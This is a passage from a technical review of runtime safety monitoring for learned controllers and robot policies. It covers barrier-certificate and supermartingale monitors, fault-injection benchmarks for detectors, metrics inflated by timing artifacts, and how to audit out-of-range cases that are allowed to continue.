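For complicated systems, designers often train a neural network to act as $B$. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, penalise each broken condition on sampled states:

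$$w_1 \max(0, B(x') - B(x)) + w_2 \max(0, 1 - B(x_u)) + w_3 \max(0, B(x_0) - b).$$

Here $x'$ is a state that followed $x$, $x_u$ is an unsafe state, $x_0$ is a starting state, and the weights $w$ set the importance of each condition. The output layer keeps $B$ above zero. A designer can train the policy alongside $B$, so that the policy learns actions that tend to lower the value of $B$.

A low penalty doesn't prove that the certificate is valid, because the samples don't cover every state. Cao and colleagues also use only one next state for each $x$, since a real system can rarely return to exactly the same state. Suppose $B$ is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1. The expected change is zero, which is allowed, but the penalty averages 0.05 because it counts the rises and ignores the falls. In one of their systems, an oscillator with a learned policy, they found a state where $B$ was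 at most 0.127 and its expected next value was at least 0.133, so that certificate was invalid from the start, without any change in the environment.

It helps to check a safe set after learning it. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrected a learned safe set for a simulated rocket landing with six state variables, then sampled a million states from the corrected set. The rocket failed to land safely from about five of them.

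Even a correct proof covers only the modelled dynamics. Suppose the lander's engine is 14% weaker than its designers assumed, so its thrust provides 3.1 m/s² and slows the descent by only 1.5 m/s each second at full power. A craft descending at 9 m/s from a height of 20 metres is inside the certified set, but even at full thrust it would hit the ground at $\sqrt{81 - 60}$, or about 4.6 m/s.

Designers can allow for some error in advance. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) computes safe landing states for a craft whose engine can deliver 60 m/s², under any disturbance of up to 10 m/s². The worst disturbance cuts the available braking from 50.2 to 40.2 m/s², so the safe set shrinks. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves forward invariance for every parameter value in a range that someone has to specify.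 In *Safe Position and Attitude Control for Landing on Small Celestial Bodies* (2026), the first version of the safe set depends on an unknown part of the dynamics, so a controller can't use it directly.

### Betting against a barrier certificate

Cao and colleagues' monitor tests, while the system runs, the hypothesis that the certificate's last condition holds, meaning that $B$ does not rise on average, whatever has happened so far. The other conditions don't depend on the dynamics, so designers can enforce them in advance.

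The monitor needs only one trajectory. Before each step it chooses a bet $\lambda_t \ge 0$, and after the step it updates its evidence, an e-process that starts at 1:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big).$$

With a bet of 5, a rise in $B$ from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and a fall to 0.08 multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate holds, the evidence reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs. This guarantee needs no calibration set and holds even when gusts cluster. If the clusters make $B$ rise on average, the certificate is wrong and the alarm is correct.

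The simplest bet, $\lambda_t = 1/B(x_t)$, makes the evidence equal to the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. A run that began at 0.1 would raise an alarm only when $B$ reached 2, twice the level that marks an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues instead set the bet by dividing a sum of recent changes in $B$ by a sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. They bet nothing when the first sum is negative, and they cap the bet at $1/B(x_t)$ to keep the evidence from going below zero. If $B$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and climbs back, the simplest bet returns the evidence to where it began, while betting nothing during the fall could have doubled it.

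The alarm rule for a run of at most $K$ steps is

$$M_t \ge \frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate and $a$ sets the monitor's patience. With $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is always 20. In the main experiments, the threshold starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20 by step 400, which prevents alarms over brief early fluctuations. An impatient version starts at about 7 and rises to 20, but its false-alarm rate can be as high as 13.6%.

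Cao and colleagues ran each of their small systems 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. On two systems with valid certificates and a constant threshold, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. The table gives the results for invalid certificates. The update in the last column retrained $B$ for the first system and both $B$ and the policy for the second. For the robot arm, it corrected the policy's commands.

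| System | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs | Unsafe if stopped at the alarm | Unsafe after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with an added random push | 47.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with a learned policy | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% | 0.04% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the push began at step 100 and broke the certificate's condition, but no run left the safe set within its 400 steps. Retraining $B$ alone removed every alarm, although the oscillator behaved exactly as before. An absence of alarms after retraining doesn't prove the new certificate is valid.

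In simulation, the arm was controlled by π0.5, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and written instructions. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Three of the six faults rotated the arm's commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands, and the other two pushed the hand with a force of 10 or 25 newtons. Locking the joints after an alarm reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180, and there were no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm.

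These results depend on favourable conditions. Cao and colleagues used the impatient threshold with $\alpha = 0.1$, which permits false alarms in up to 27% of runs, and 30 normal runs are too few to measure the true rate precisely. With the patient threshold, 36% of faulty runs were still unsafe. $B$ also received 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. Locking the joints is a safe response for an arm, but a lander that cuts its engine in mid-air crashes, so it would need a manoeuvre such as full braking, started while there was still room to complete it.

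### Sixteen controllers and their certificates

A barrier certificate is one kind of supermartingale certificate, a function whose expected value must fall at a stated rate or at least not rise. Other kinds prove that a system will reach a target or settle down. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests the expected change for any supermartingale certificate.

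In the example, a robot starts 10 units from a target. Each step moves it 0.01 forwards, or 0.01 backwards if it slips. In the designer's model it slips a quarter of the time, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance, which must keep falling at this rate or faster. The real ground has a hill where the robot slips more often.

The monitor scores a slip as $W = 3/4$ and a forward step as $W = -1/4$, so the average score is zero if the model is right. It then multiplies its evidence by $1 + \lambda W$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a slip multiplies the evidence by 1.15 and a forward step by 0.95. The evidence would reach 20 after about 68 steps if the robot slipped half the time, and after about 380 steps if it slipped 31% of the time.

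Giacobbe and colleagues keep part of the starting capital in reserve and open new accounts every 256 observations, so that a long normal stretch can't use up all the evidence before a fault begins. The shares never add up to more than one, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. But late accounts start small. The tenth receives 1/110 of the capital, so it would have to grow 2,200-fold to trigger an alarm on its own.

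They also choose bets in three ways: by weighting all stored scores equally, by favouring recent scores, or by favouring scores from nearby states. The third way suits a fault that appears only in certain places, such as the hill, because the monitor can use scores from earlier visits.

The main test with neural networks used 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates from earlier work. It ran each pair 50 times at each of three strengths of one disturbance.

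| System | Pairs | Disturbance | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 4 | Slips that depend on the terrain | 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Linear system, two layouts | 8 | Fluctuating sensor offset | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 |
| Pendulum | 2 | Random torque away from upright | 0.075, 0.10, 0.125 |
| Triple integrator | 2 | Actuator bias | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 |

The alarm rate depends heavily on which condition the monitor tests. When the monitor tested only that the certificate did not rise on average, it raised an alarm in 43% of runs using nearby states and in about 11% using either alternative. When it required a small decrease at every step, these rates rose to 81% and 76% on the same trajectories.

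It is unclear how many of these alarms were correct, because nobody has verified the certificates for the systems as tested, even without a disturbance. Giacobbe and colleagues had slowed the systems' motion and weakened some controllers to obtain longer runs. Their tests on a heated building, two water tanks and a standard linear controller are more informative, because they could compute the expected changes exactly. With an 8% loss of heating, the certificate's condition failed on about a quarter of steps. Betting from nearby states detected this in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, and the other two methods never detected it. When the linear controller was weakened by 5%, the condition failed on every step, but no method detected this in more than 19 of 50 runs. When it was weakened by 20%, all three methods detected the failure in every run.

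### How often to read a sensor

Wang uses a different kind of certificate to decide how long an agent can rely on a forecast. If small errors in a world model grow at rate $\lambda$ per step, its prediction horizon for a tolerated error $\epsilon$ is

$$T = \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.27$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, that is about six steps.

In the monitoring experiment, a simulated running robot followed its learned policy while the monitor read an expensive sensor only occasionally. Between readings, the monitor forecast the state with a publicly available world model. At each reading, it compared the forecast with the true state, raised an alarm if the relative error exceeded 0.2, and restarted the forecast from the true state. Wang set the interval between readings to a third of the published horizon, with a minimum of two steps. The monitor detected every actuator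 freeze with all three trained versions of the model, with a median delay of at most one interval. These detection results don't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a healthy robot.

The division by three was necessary because the forecasts typically stayed within the tolerated error for only 0.43, 0.50 and 0.67 of the published horizon. This model has no built-in symmetry, so Wang describes its horizon as a candidate that needs checking against measured errors, rather than the guarantee the paper's title suggests. In a test on 84 public models, the method withheld a horizon for 42, and only 11 of the other 42 horizons were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one. For V-JEPA 2-AC, a much larger robot world model from Meta, the calculated horizon was about nine steps, but the error on real robot recordings exceeded the limit after one step.

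Symmetry made the horizon more trustworthy in a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables and a fixed number of permitted readings. Wang used the same forecaster throughout and changed only the model that scheduled the readings. Forecasts exceeded the tolerated error on a median of 10% of steps with a symmetric model and 63% with an ordinary one. The ordinary model overestimated the growth rate about 3.4-fold, so its schedule used up the readings too early.

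### What a certificate alarm means

An alarm from a barrier or supermartingale monitor is evidence that the safety argument no longer fits the observed system, but it doesn't mean that harm is imminent. On the gentlest version of Giacobbe and colleagues' hill, the robot still approaches its target on average, but more slowly than the certificate requires. When a 10-newton force pushed Cao and colleagues' robot arm, the monitor raised an alarm in half of the 30 runs, though none would have left the workspace. Locking the joints stopped two runs that would otherwise have completed their task.

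Harm can also occur without an alarm. If $B$ is 0.3 at the start of a flight, the certificate allows up to 30% of such flights to end badly, so a crash may be consistent with the certificate.

A distance detector may respond to the same shift later than a certificate monitor. When the lander's engine is 14% weaker, the craft may pass through familiar heights and speeds for most of the descent, so a distance detector might not raise an alarm until the craft was low and too fast. A certificate monitor could start gathering evidence earlier if $B$ rose during the weak burns. Giacobbe and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a process moves around a ring and the force pulling it back to the ring is weakened by up to 75% in one sector. This violated the certificate's condition even while the process stayed close to its usual path. They didn't run a distance detector, but one that used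 only position would probably have detected little change.

If a gust carries the lander far to the right while it still has plenty of height, the distance is large at once, but $B$ may jump only once and then change as the certificate requires, which produces little evidence against the certificate. If the engine is stronger than expected, a forward model's prediction error rises, but the certificate monitor doesn't respond as long as the policy compensates, because it counts only changes that make $B$ rise.

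The lack of an alarm is reassuring only where $B$ is accurate. Far from the training data, a learned $B$ may be low and steady only because there were no samples there to correct it with, and the monitor could not detect this. A distance alarm would at least show that the craft had reached states where there was no good reason to trust the certificate.

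## How detectors are tested and what inflates their scores

Real faults are too rare to show whether a detector works, so researchers usually cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection, and check whether the detector's score rises. The results depend heavily on how they inject the faults and which normal scores they compare with the faulty ones.

### Edited recordings and live faults

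The simplest way to test a detector is to edit a recording. A tester takes a recording of a normal flight, picks a step, and adds noise to every reading from there on. The flight itself doesn't change, so every detector gets the same data.

This doesn't work for a stuck engine. If the tester changed the command log to show the left engine firing at every step, the recorded positions would still show a craft following its original commands. A forward model would easily detect the mismatch, but no real flight would contain it. The engine has to stick during the flight, so that the craft veers off and the policy reacts.

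OOD-RL-Bench uses both methods. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to normal flights by one trained lander policy, then tested them on nine faults, using 20 flights of 500 steps per fault. Each fault began at step 166. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. A flight without an alarm counts as 334, the number of steps left after the fault begins.

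| Fault | Method | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Edited | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Edited | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Variables shuffled across time | Edited | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Edited | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Edited | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
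| Stuck engine command | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement too large | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements that grow over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The window-statistics detector summarises recent readings by their averages, spreads and similar measures. It was nearly perfect on three of the edited recordings, where the readings jump in ways no flight produces. The two hardest faults leave most of the data looking normal, because delayed readings are all genuine and the main-engine fault has no effect on steps when that engine is off. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, PEDM would have had to flag about 85% of normal steps for delayed readings and 88% for the main-engine fault.

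Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from picking the best of eight detectors after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one in advance. PEDM had the highest average score across the nine faults, at 0.874.

Another weakness of edited recordings is that the policy chose its commands from the true readings, not the edited ones. If the sensors were really delayed, the policy would choose each command from the old reading, so the command and the reading would match. A detector that scores each state together with its command could therefore do better in the benchmark than in flight.

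### Comparing scores at the same step

When a fault starts partway through a flight, the obvious way to test a detector is to compare its scores before and after the fault. On this test, the Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast a flight diverges from its nearest normal neighbour, appeared to do very well, with an average AUROC of 0.901.

Mittag and colleagues then tested the detectors on flights with no fault, but labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty. The Lyapunov detector still reached 0.812. Its scores rise during normal flights, which means much of its apparent skill came from telling late steps from early ones. PEDM and four other detectors got between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density got 0.376 because its scores tend to fall during normal flights, so a before-and-after comparison would probably underrate it.

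Matched-time comparison removes the effect of this drift. Each faulty flight has a clean twin with the same policy and random seed but no fault. The tester compares the two flights' scores at each step after the fault begins, so step 300 of the faulty flight is compared with step 300 of the twin. Normal drift affects both flights, so it can no longer be mistaken for detection. Under this comparison, the Lyapunov detector fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, and PEDM fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

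For live faults, clean and faulty runs are matched only by time step. By step 300, the clean lander may be resting on the pad while the faulty one is still hovering, so the comparison includes every difference between hovering and resting. Mittag and colleagues intend this, since those differences are consequences of the fault, but it means a high score doesn't show that the detector recognised the fault itself.

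An operator also has no matching clean run to compare with, and needs a threshold that works despite the drift. Calibrating by timestep, as ACTI does, is one way to set such a threshold.

### Faults that never happened

In their later study of ACTI, Mittag and colleagues repeated the clean-run test with fifteen detectors on six tasks. Eight of them, including PEDM and ACTI itself, separated the "faulty" steps from the normal ones by a statistically significant margin, although there were no faults. The single forward model passed the test even though it measures prediction error much as PEDM does, so the type of detector is a poor guide to whether its scores will drift.

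They also checked that matching doesn't remove real evidence along with the drift. They randomly swapped the labels between each faulty run and its clean twin in blocks of 25 steps, recalculated the AUROC, and repeated this 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors, including the Lyapunov detector, did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones.

In a pilot study with one policy and before-and-after comparisons, giving the detector the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the stricter test, which used matched times and ten policies per task, the gain was 0.010. Because the timing and the number of policies both changed, it isn't clear how much of the original gain was due to drift and how much to chance from testing only one policy.

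### A clock that reads no sensors

The length of a run can inflate scores too. Robot trials often stop as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed trials continue until time runs out. A monitor that may raise an alarm at any step then has more chances to do so in a failed run, and it can identify failures just by waiting until the successful runs have ended.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector can perform using only elapsed time. They reran FIPER, Römer and colleagues' two-signal robot monitor, alongside a clock whose score is the number of steps so far. The clock had the same calibration and alarm rules as FIPER but used no camera images, sensor readings or actions.

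They compared the two by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0.5. On PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. Every failed run lasted the full 38 steps and almost every success ended earlier, so the clock flagged all the failures and left 94% of the successes alone. FIPER flagged 98% of the failures but left only 44% of the successes alone.

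FIPER scored below the clock mainly because of false alarms. The lower score doesn't mean that FIPER only tracks elapsed time. In a separate check at one calibration setting, Li and colleagues found that only 21% of its correct alarms on PushT came after the time by which about 95% of successful calibration runs had ended. The problem is with the measure, since a balanced accuracy of 0.712 looks respectable without the clock's 0.971 for comparison.

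### The most a clock can score

Li and colleagues also derived a limit on what any rule based only on elapsed time can achieve. Let $F_S(\tau)$ be the share of successful runs that have ended by step $\tau$, and $F_F(\tau)$ the share of failed runs. A clock that alarms just after step $\tau$ leaves a share $F_S(\tau)$ of the successes alone and flags a share $1 - F_F(\tau)$ of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so with the best choice of step it reaches

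$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D^+), \qquad D^+ = \max_\tau\,[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)].$$

If 90% of successes and 10% of failures have ended by step 30, and the gap between the two percentages is never wider at any other step, then $D^+$ is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.9.

Anyone can compute this ceiling from a list of run lengths and outcomes, before running a detector. Li and colleagues computed it for 25 sets of robot runs released by three projects, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most or many successful runs also continued to the time limit, so run length was a weak predictor of the outcome.

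To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues collected 816 new simulated runs with a pretrained robot policy and changed only the stopping rule. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run continued to a fixed limit and 0.965 when the same runs stopped at success. They acknowledge that this outcome was almost guaranteed, because every failure ran to the limit and they had set the clock's threshold from the lengths of successful runs. The experiment still demonstrates that a tester can create a near-perfect score without changing the robot or the monitor.

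### Giving less credit for late alarms

Römer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that a monitor could score well by waiting until the last step. They proposed a measure, time-weighted accuracy, that gives less credit for later alarms. Detecting a failure earns a full point at the first step and nothing at the end of the longest allowed run. The table compares FIPER with the clock on both measures. The last column gives FIPER's balanced accuracy a quarter of the way through, counting only runs that were still going. The clock scores exactly 0.5 there because all of those runs have lasted equally long.

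| Task | FIPER, balanced | Clock, balanced | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted | FIPER at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.669 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | Too few runs |

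The clock matched or beat FIPER on balanced accuracy in four of the five tasks, but it didn't beat FIPER on time-weighted accuracy in any. FIPER was clearly ahead in stacking and rope folding, so it has some real ability to give early warning in those two tasks, although rope folding had only 20 test runs.

Time-weighting doesn't completely solve the problem. The clock, like FIPER, had to set its threshold from successful calibration runs, but an ideal rule based only on elapsed time could have reached 0.646 in stacking and 0.570 on PushT, both slightly above FIPER. The scores are also easy to misread, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run gets 0.5, not far below FIPER's 0.554 on PushT. Among PushT runs still in progress, FIPER did no better than chance at any of the points Li and colleagues checked.

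A later test measured how much camera images improve a predictor that already has the elapsed time, the robot's state and its actions. In 1,248 new runs of two simulated tasks, adding the images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, below the target of 0.02 set in advance. The policy uses the camera, so its actions may already contain much of the visual information.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

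Even a monitor that predicts failure better than elapsed time alone may not be useful. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of a simulated robot at many points in each run, then restarted from those points 128,340 times to test different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had a saved point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if left to continue, by a cautious estimate. Allowing a short scripted recovery as well raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached that threshold from any saved point, however early.

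The operator could instead stop the run, reset the robot and try again. This saves time on a run that would have failed but wastes a run that would have succeeded. If a share $p$ of runs fail, the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S}{C},$$

where $S$ is the average saving per failed run and $C$ is the extra cost of a false alarm. Suppose 14% of runs fail, the saving is worth 0.2 resets, and a false alarm costs 1.2. The limit is then about 2.7%.

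Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found limits between 2.0% and 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step. With one real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, each completed task cost more than it would have if the alarms had been ignored. The real monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons that used conventional measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of the 15 based on cost.

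These limits are so low partly because a failure in this study only wasted time, at most 220 steps. If a failure meant a crash, as it does for a lander, and an alarm could prevent it, $S$ would be far larger and the operator could accept many more false alarms.

### What a credible claim should report

A detector's developers should report how well trivial baselines do on the same data. One such baseline is the number of steps, which in SILENT-Bench predicted failures on airline tasks almost as well as the activations did. The identity of the task can be another. In a collection of ten simulated robot tasks, Li and colleagues predicted failure using only each task's failure rate in other runs and got an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.634 for a score based on the robot model's own output probabilities.

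Clean-run controls should go through the whole procedure, including the labels and the alarm threshold. These controls are particularly important for interpreting detection delay. For most detectors in the ACTI study, about 5% of normal steps exceeded the alarm threshold. A detector that produced independent random numbers would cross such a threshold after about 20 steps on average, whether or not there was a fault. Mahalanobis distance had a detection delay of 53 steps, and kernel density had one of 47. The comparison is a little unfair to them because real false alarms tend to cluster, which leaves longer gaps between clusters. Even so, a delay means little unless the developers also report how soon the alarm sounds in a clean run.

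The delay before an alarm depends as much on the threshold as on the detector. PEDM had the best average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench, yet took 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. In the ACTI study, which used a lower threshold and a different mix of tasks and faults, PEDM took 12.5 steps.

A developer can also raise a detector's score, without improving the detector, by testing it on more severe faults. PEDM's 0.927 for oversized movements in OOD-RL-Bench comes from the strongest of five settings, and it did much worse at the weakest. For the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues chose severities before running any detector, by measuring how much each setting changed the readings, commands or motion. They rejected a fault on a task if its effect shrank as the setting increased or if they couldn't control it reliably.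 Of 54 combinations of task and fault, 39 passed, and only four faults passed on all six tasks. The drawback is that delayed readings and the action-dependent fault, the two hardest to detect on the lander, were each excluded from four tasks and didn't count toward the main ranking.

Results should also cover several independently trained policies, as in the ACTI study, where Mittag and colleagues treated each policy as one observation. On the lander, the Lyapunov detector's mean AUROC over ten policies had a 95% interval of 0.605 to 0.715. This implies that results for single policies typically differed from the mean by about 0.09, which is more than the gap between many competing detectors.

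Finally, developers should test on fault types that they did not use while designing the detector. Mittag and colleagues warn that later detectors can overfit to their published set of faults. Developers should also choose a detector's settings on runs that are not used for testing. Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's window length and threshold type using the test runs. When Li and colleagues chose them on separate runs, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 in rope folding.

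The held-out set should also include harmless changes. Li and colleagues scored 20 real chair-pushing runs by how far the camera images lay from those of successful runs, and the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.94. When they covered the middle quarter of every test image with a black square, the distances rose about thirteenfold and the AUROC fell to 0.33.

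## Auditing the out-of-range cases that are let through

Even a well-tested monitor misses some out-of-range cases, and operators knowingly let others continue. An audit checks how these cases turned out so that the operator can decide whether to keep letting similar ones through.

### Three routes to acceptance

Suppose the lander's designers specify it for winds of up to 10 metres per second, and it flies in a wind of 15. The monitor may miss the change, so nobody makes a decision. It may raise an alarm that a person or a standing rule overrides. Or the designers may have raised the limit to 20, so the flight no longer counts as out of range.

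| Why the flight continued | What to record | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed it | Scores for all flights, and wind readings from another source | How many out-of-range flights raise no alarm, and how many of those end badly? |
| A person or rule overrode the alarm | The score, the reason, and who or what decided | Did flights excused for this reason turn out as expected? |
| The designers widened the range | The old and new limits, the date and the evidence | Does the evidence cover the whole of the new range? |

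Widening the range reduces the number of alarms without changing how the craft flies, so an auditor should also keep counting the flights that exceed the old limit.

Reviewing a monitor's alarms can't show how many out-of-range flights it missed. Suppose reviewers examine all 200 alarms from one month and find that 120 of them, or 60%, were for flights that really were out of range. The monitor could have missed no out-of-range flights or 1,000 of them, and the review would give the same result. A guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't help either, because it covers only normal flights.

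### Does detection make an agent safer?

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes and had no dangerous drops. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change.

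The fallback was to stop moving the arm. They reran each episode that had a drop, stopping the arm earlier each time until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as in time if it came before that point. The last two columns give results for PEDM, the forward-model detector from their earlier paper.

| Change | Successes | Episodes with a drop | Drops that stopping could prevent | Drops with a timely alarm | Drop-free episodes with an alarm |
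|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

The usual measure, AUROC, barely reflected these differences. When Haider and colleagues tested only how well detectors told changed episodes from ordinary ones, three detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.9. Their average rates of timely alarms were 65% (PEDM), 52% (a nearest-neighbour detector) and 55% (a network that predicts several steps ahead).

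At PEDM's rates, the monitor would have raised timely alarms for about 122 of the 198 drops, which could have made the arm much safer. But it would also have stopped about 227 of the 302 episodes without a drop. This comparison slightly understates the detector's performance, because a late alarm counts as a miss in an episode with a drop but as a false alarm in one without. Some of the alarms were probably noise, since the threshold flagged about 1% of normal steps and an episode has many steps.

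These results are the best argument for accepting some unfamiliar cases. The policy moved the heavy box successfully in 82 of 100 episodes, and stopping at every sign of unfamiliarity would have prevented many of those successes. Haider and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind are sensitive but not specific, and that whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous depends on the task.

However, a successful episode can still be harmful. The heavy box caused 18 failures and led to drops in 30 episodes, so at least 12 successful episodes included a drop. An operator who recorded only whether the box reached its target would have accepted those episodes.

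### Why a few good landings are not enough

It may be reasonable to let one flight continue in winds above the limit if the craft is high up and a fallback is ready. Raising the limit is a much bigger step because it allows every later flight in such winds to continue without an alarm.

Suppose the lander has landed safely 20 times in a wind of 15 metres per second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, notes that 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, at 95% confidence. Fifty trials without a failure lower this limit to 5.8%. The survey adds that such bounds don't establish robustness to further shifts. If the wind was steady in all 20 landings, they provide little evidence of how the lander would handle gusts.

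*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) describes the more basic problem that the audit record may not contain the information that matters. In one example, an agent proposes a new rule for who may access a system that passes every check on stored requests. Whether the rule later causes harm depends on who uses a sensitive route after deployment, which the stored requests don't show.

They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical audit records in all 50 rounds. Nine decision rules, given the same random draws, made the same decisions for both members of every pair. If a rule declines to decide with probability $r$, it must make the wrong decision in at least one of the two deployments with probability

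$$\frac{1-r}{2}$$

or more. A rule that declines 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of them. Behera and Payal made the records identical on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But when it does happen, further analysis of the same record can't help, and the operator needs outcomes from the new conditions.

### Stopping, handing over and recovering

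An operator who rejects a case needs a fallback for the agent. Even for a robot arm, stopping isn't always enough. In the moving-box test it could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, and the arm would have had to stop about 20 steps before the drop on average. A lander could hand over to a conventional controller if that controller can still land safely from the state in which it takes over.

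Another option is to return the agent to familiar conditions and let it continue from there. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) did this with a walking robot that steers by camera. They retrained the policy so that its internal features for normal images stay close to a standard bell curve, and used the distance from that curve to score how unfamiliar an image is. When the score is high, Grad-CAM traces it to the parts of the image that caused it. If the problem is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it replays its recent actions in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

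They staged each kind of failure 20 times. The table compares the full system with a version that chose its recovery actions at random.

| Failure | Detected | Handled | Handled with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Trapped by nearby obstacles | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Sudden obstacle close by | 18 | 17 | 11 |

The correct response to black images and dead ends was to ask for help, so only the last two rows measure recovery. The differences are fairly small for 20 trials, but they all favour the informed version. The robot sometimes failed to escape a trap because a misleading image region steered it back in. Wang and colleagues also had the robot walk a 300-metre route through a plaza and a park, which it completed after recovering from three failures on its own.

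Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, used an equivariance to find the way back. They trained a network $E$ to convert camera images of a robot arm into points, so that moving the hand by $a$ moves the point by the same amount:

$$E(s') = E(s) + a.$$

They then estimated how densely the training data cover each part of this space. The direction in which the density rises fastest is also a hand movement, so the arm can follow it back towards familiar states. The final action is a blend,

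$$w\,\pi(s) + (1-w)\,\pi_R(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary policy, $\pi_R$ is the recovery movement, and $w$ is close to 1 in familiar states and close to 0 in unfamiliar ones. When they pushed the hand off course at the start of a pick-and-drop task, recovery raised the success rate from 10% to 70%. On a second task, which involved pushing an object, the gain was only from 20% to 25%.

Neither method transfers easily to a lander, which can't reverse a fall or move directly to a chosen state. A familiar state may also be dangerous to reach, for instance if an obstacle is in the way. The log should therefore include recovered cases and their outcomes.

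### An audit step by step

An audit of the lander could go as follows.

1. Log every flight, with or without an alarm. The log needs the scores, the threshold, the versions of the policy, monitor and specified range, the reason the flight continued, and the outcome.
2. Draw one random sample from the flights below the threshold and another from the flagged flights that continued, before anyone looks at the outcomes.
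3. Have someone label each sampled flight as in or out of range and as harmful or harmless. This person shouldn't see the monitor's score or rely on the monitor's sensors. A faulty speed sensor could make a hard landing look soft to both the monitor and the flight log, but a camera on the ground would show what happened.
4. Work out an upper limit on the harmful share for each route to acceptance.
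5. Compare it with a limit chosen in advance, and withdraw acceptance if it is too high.

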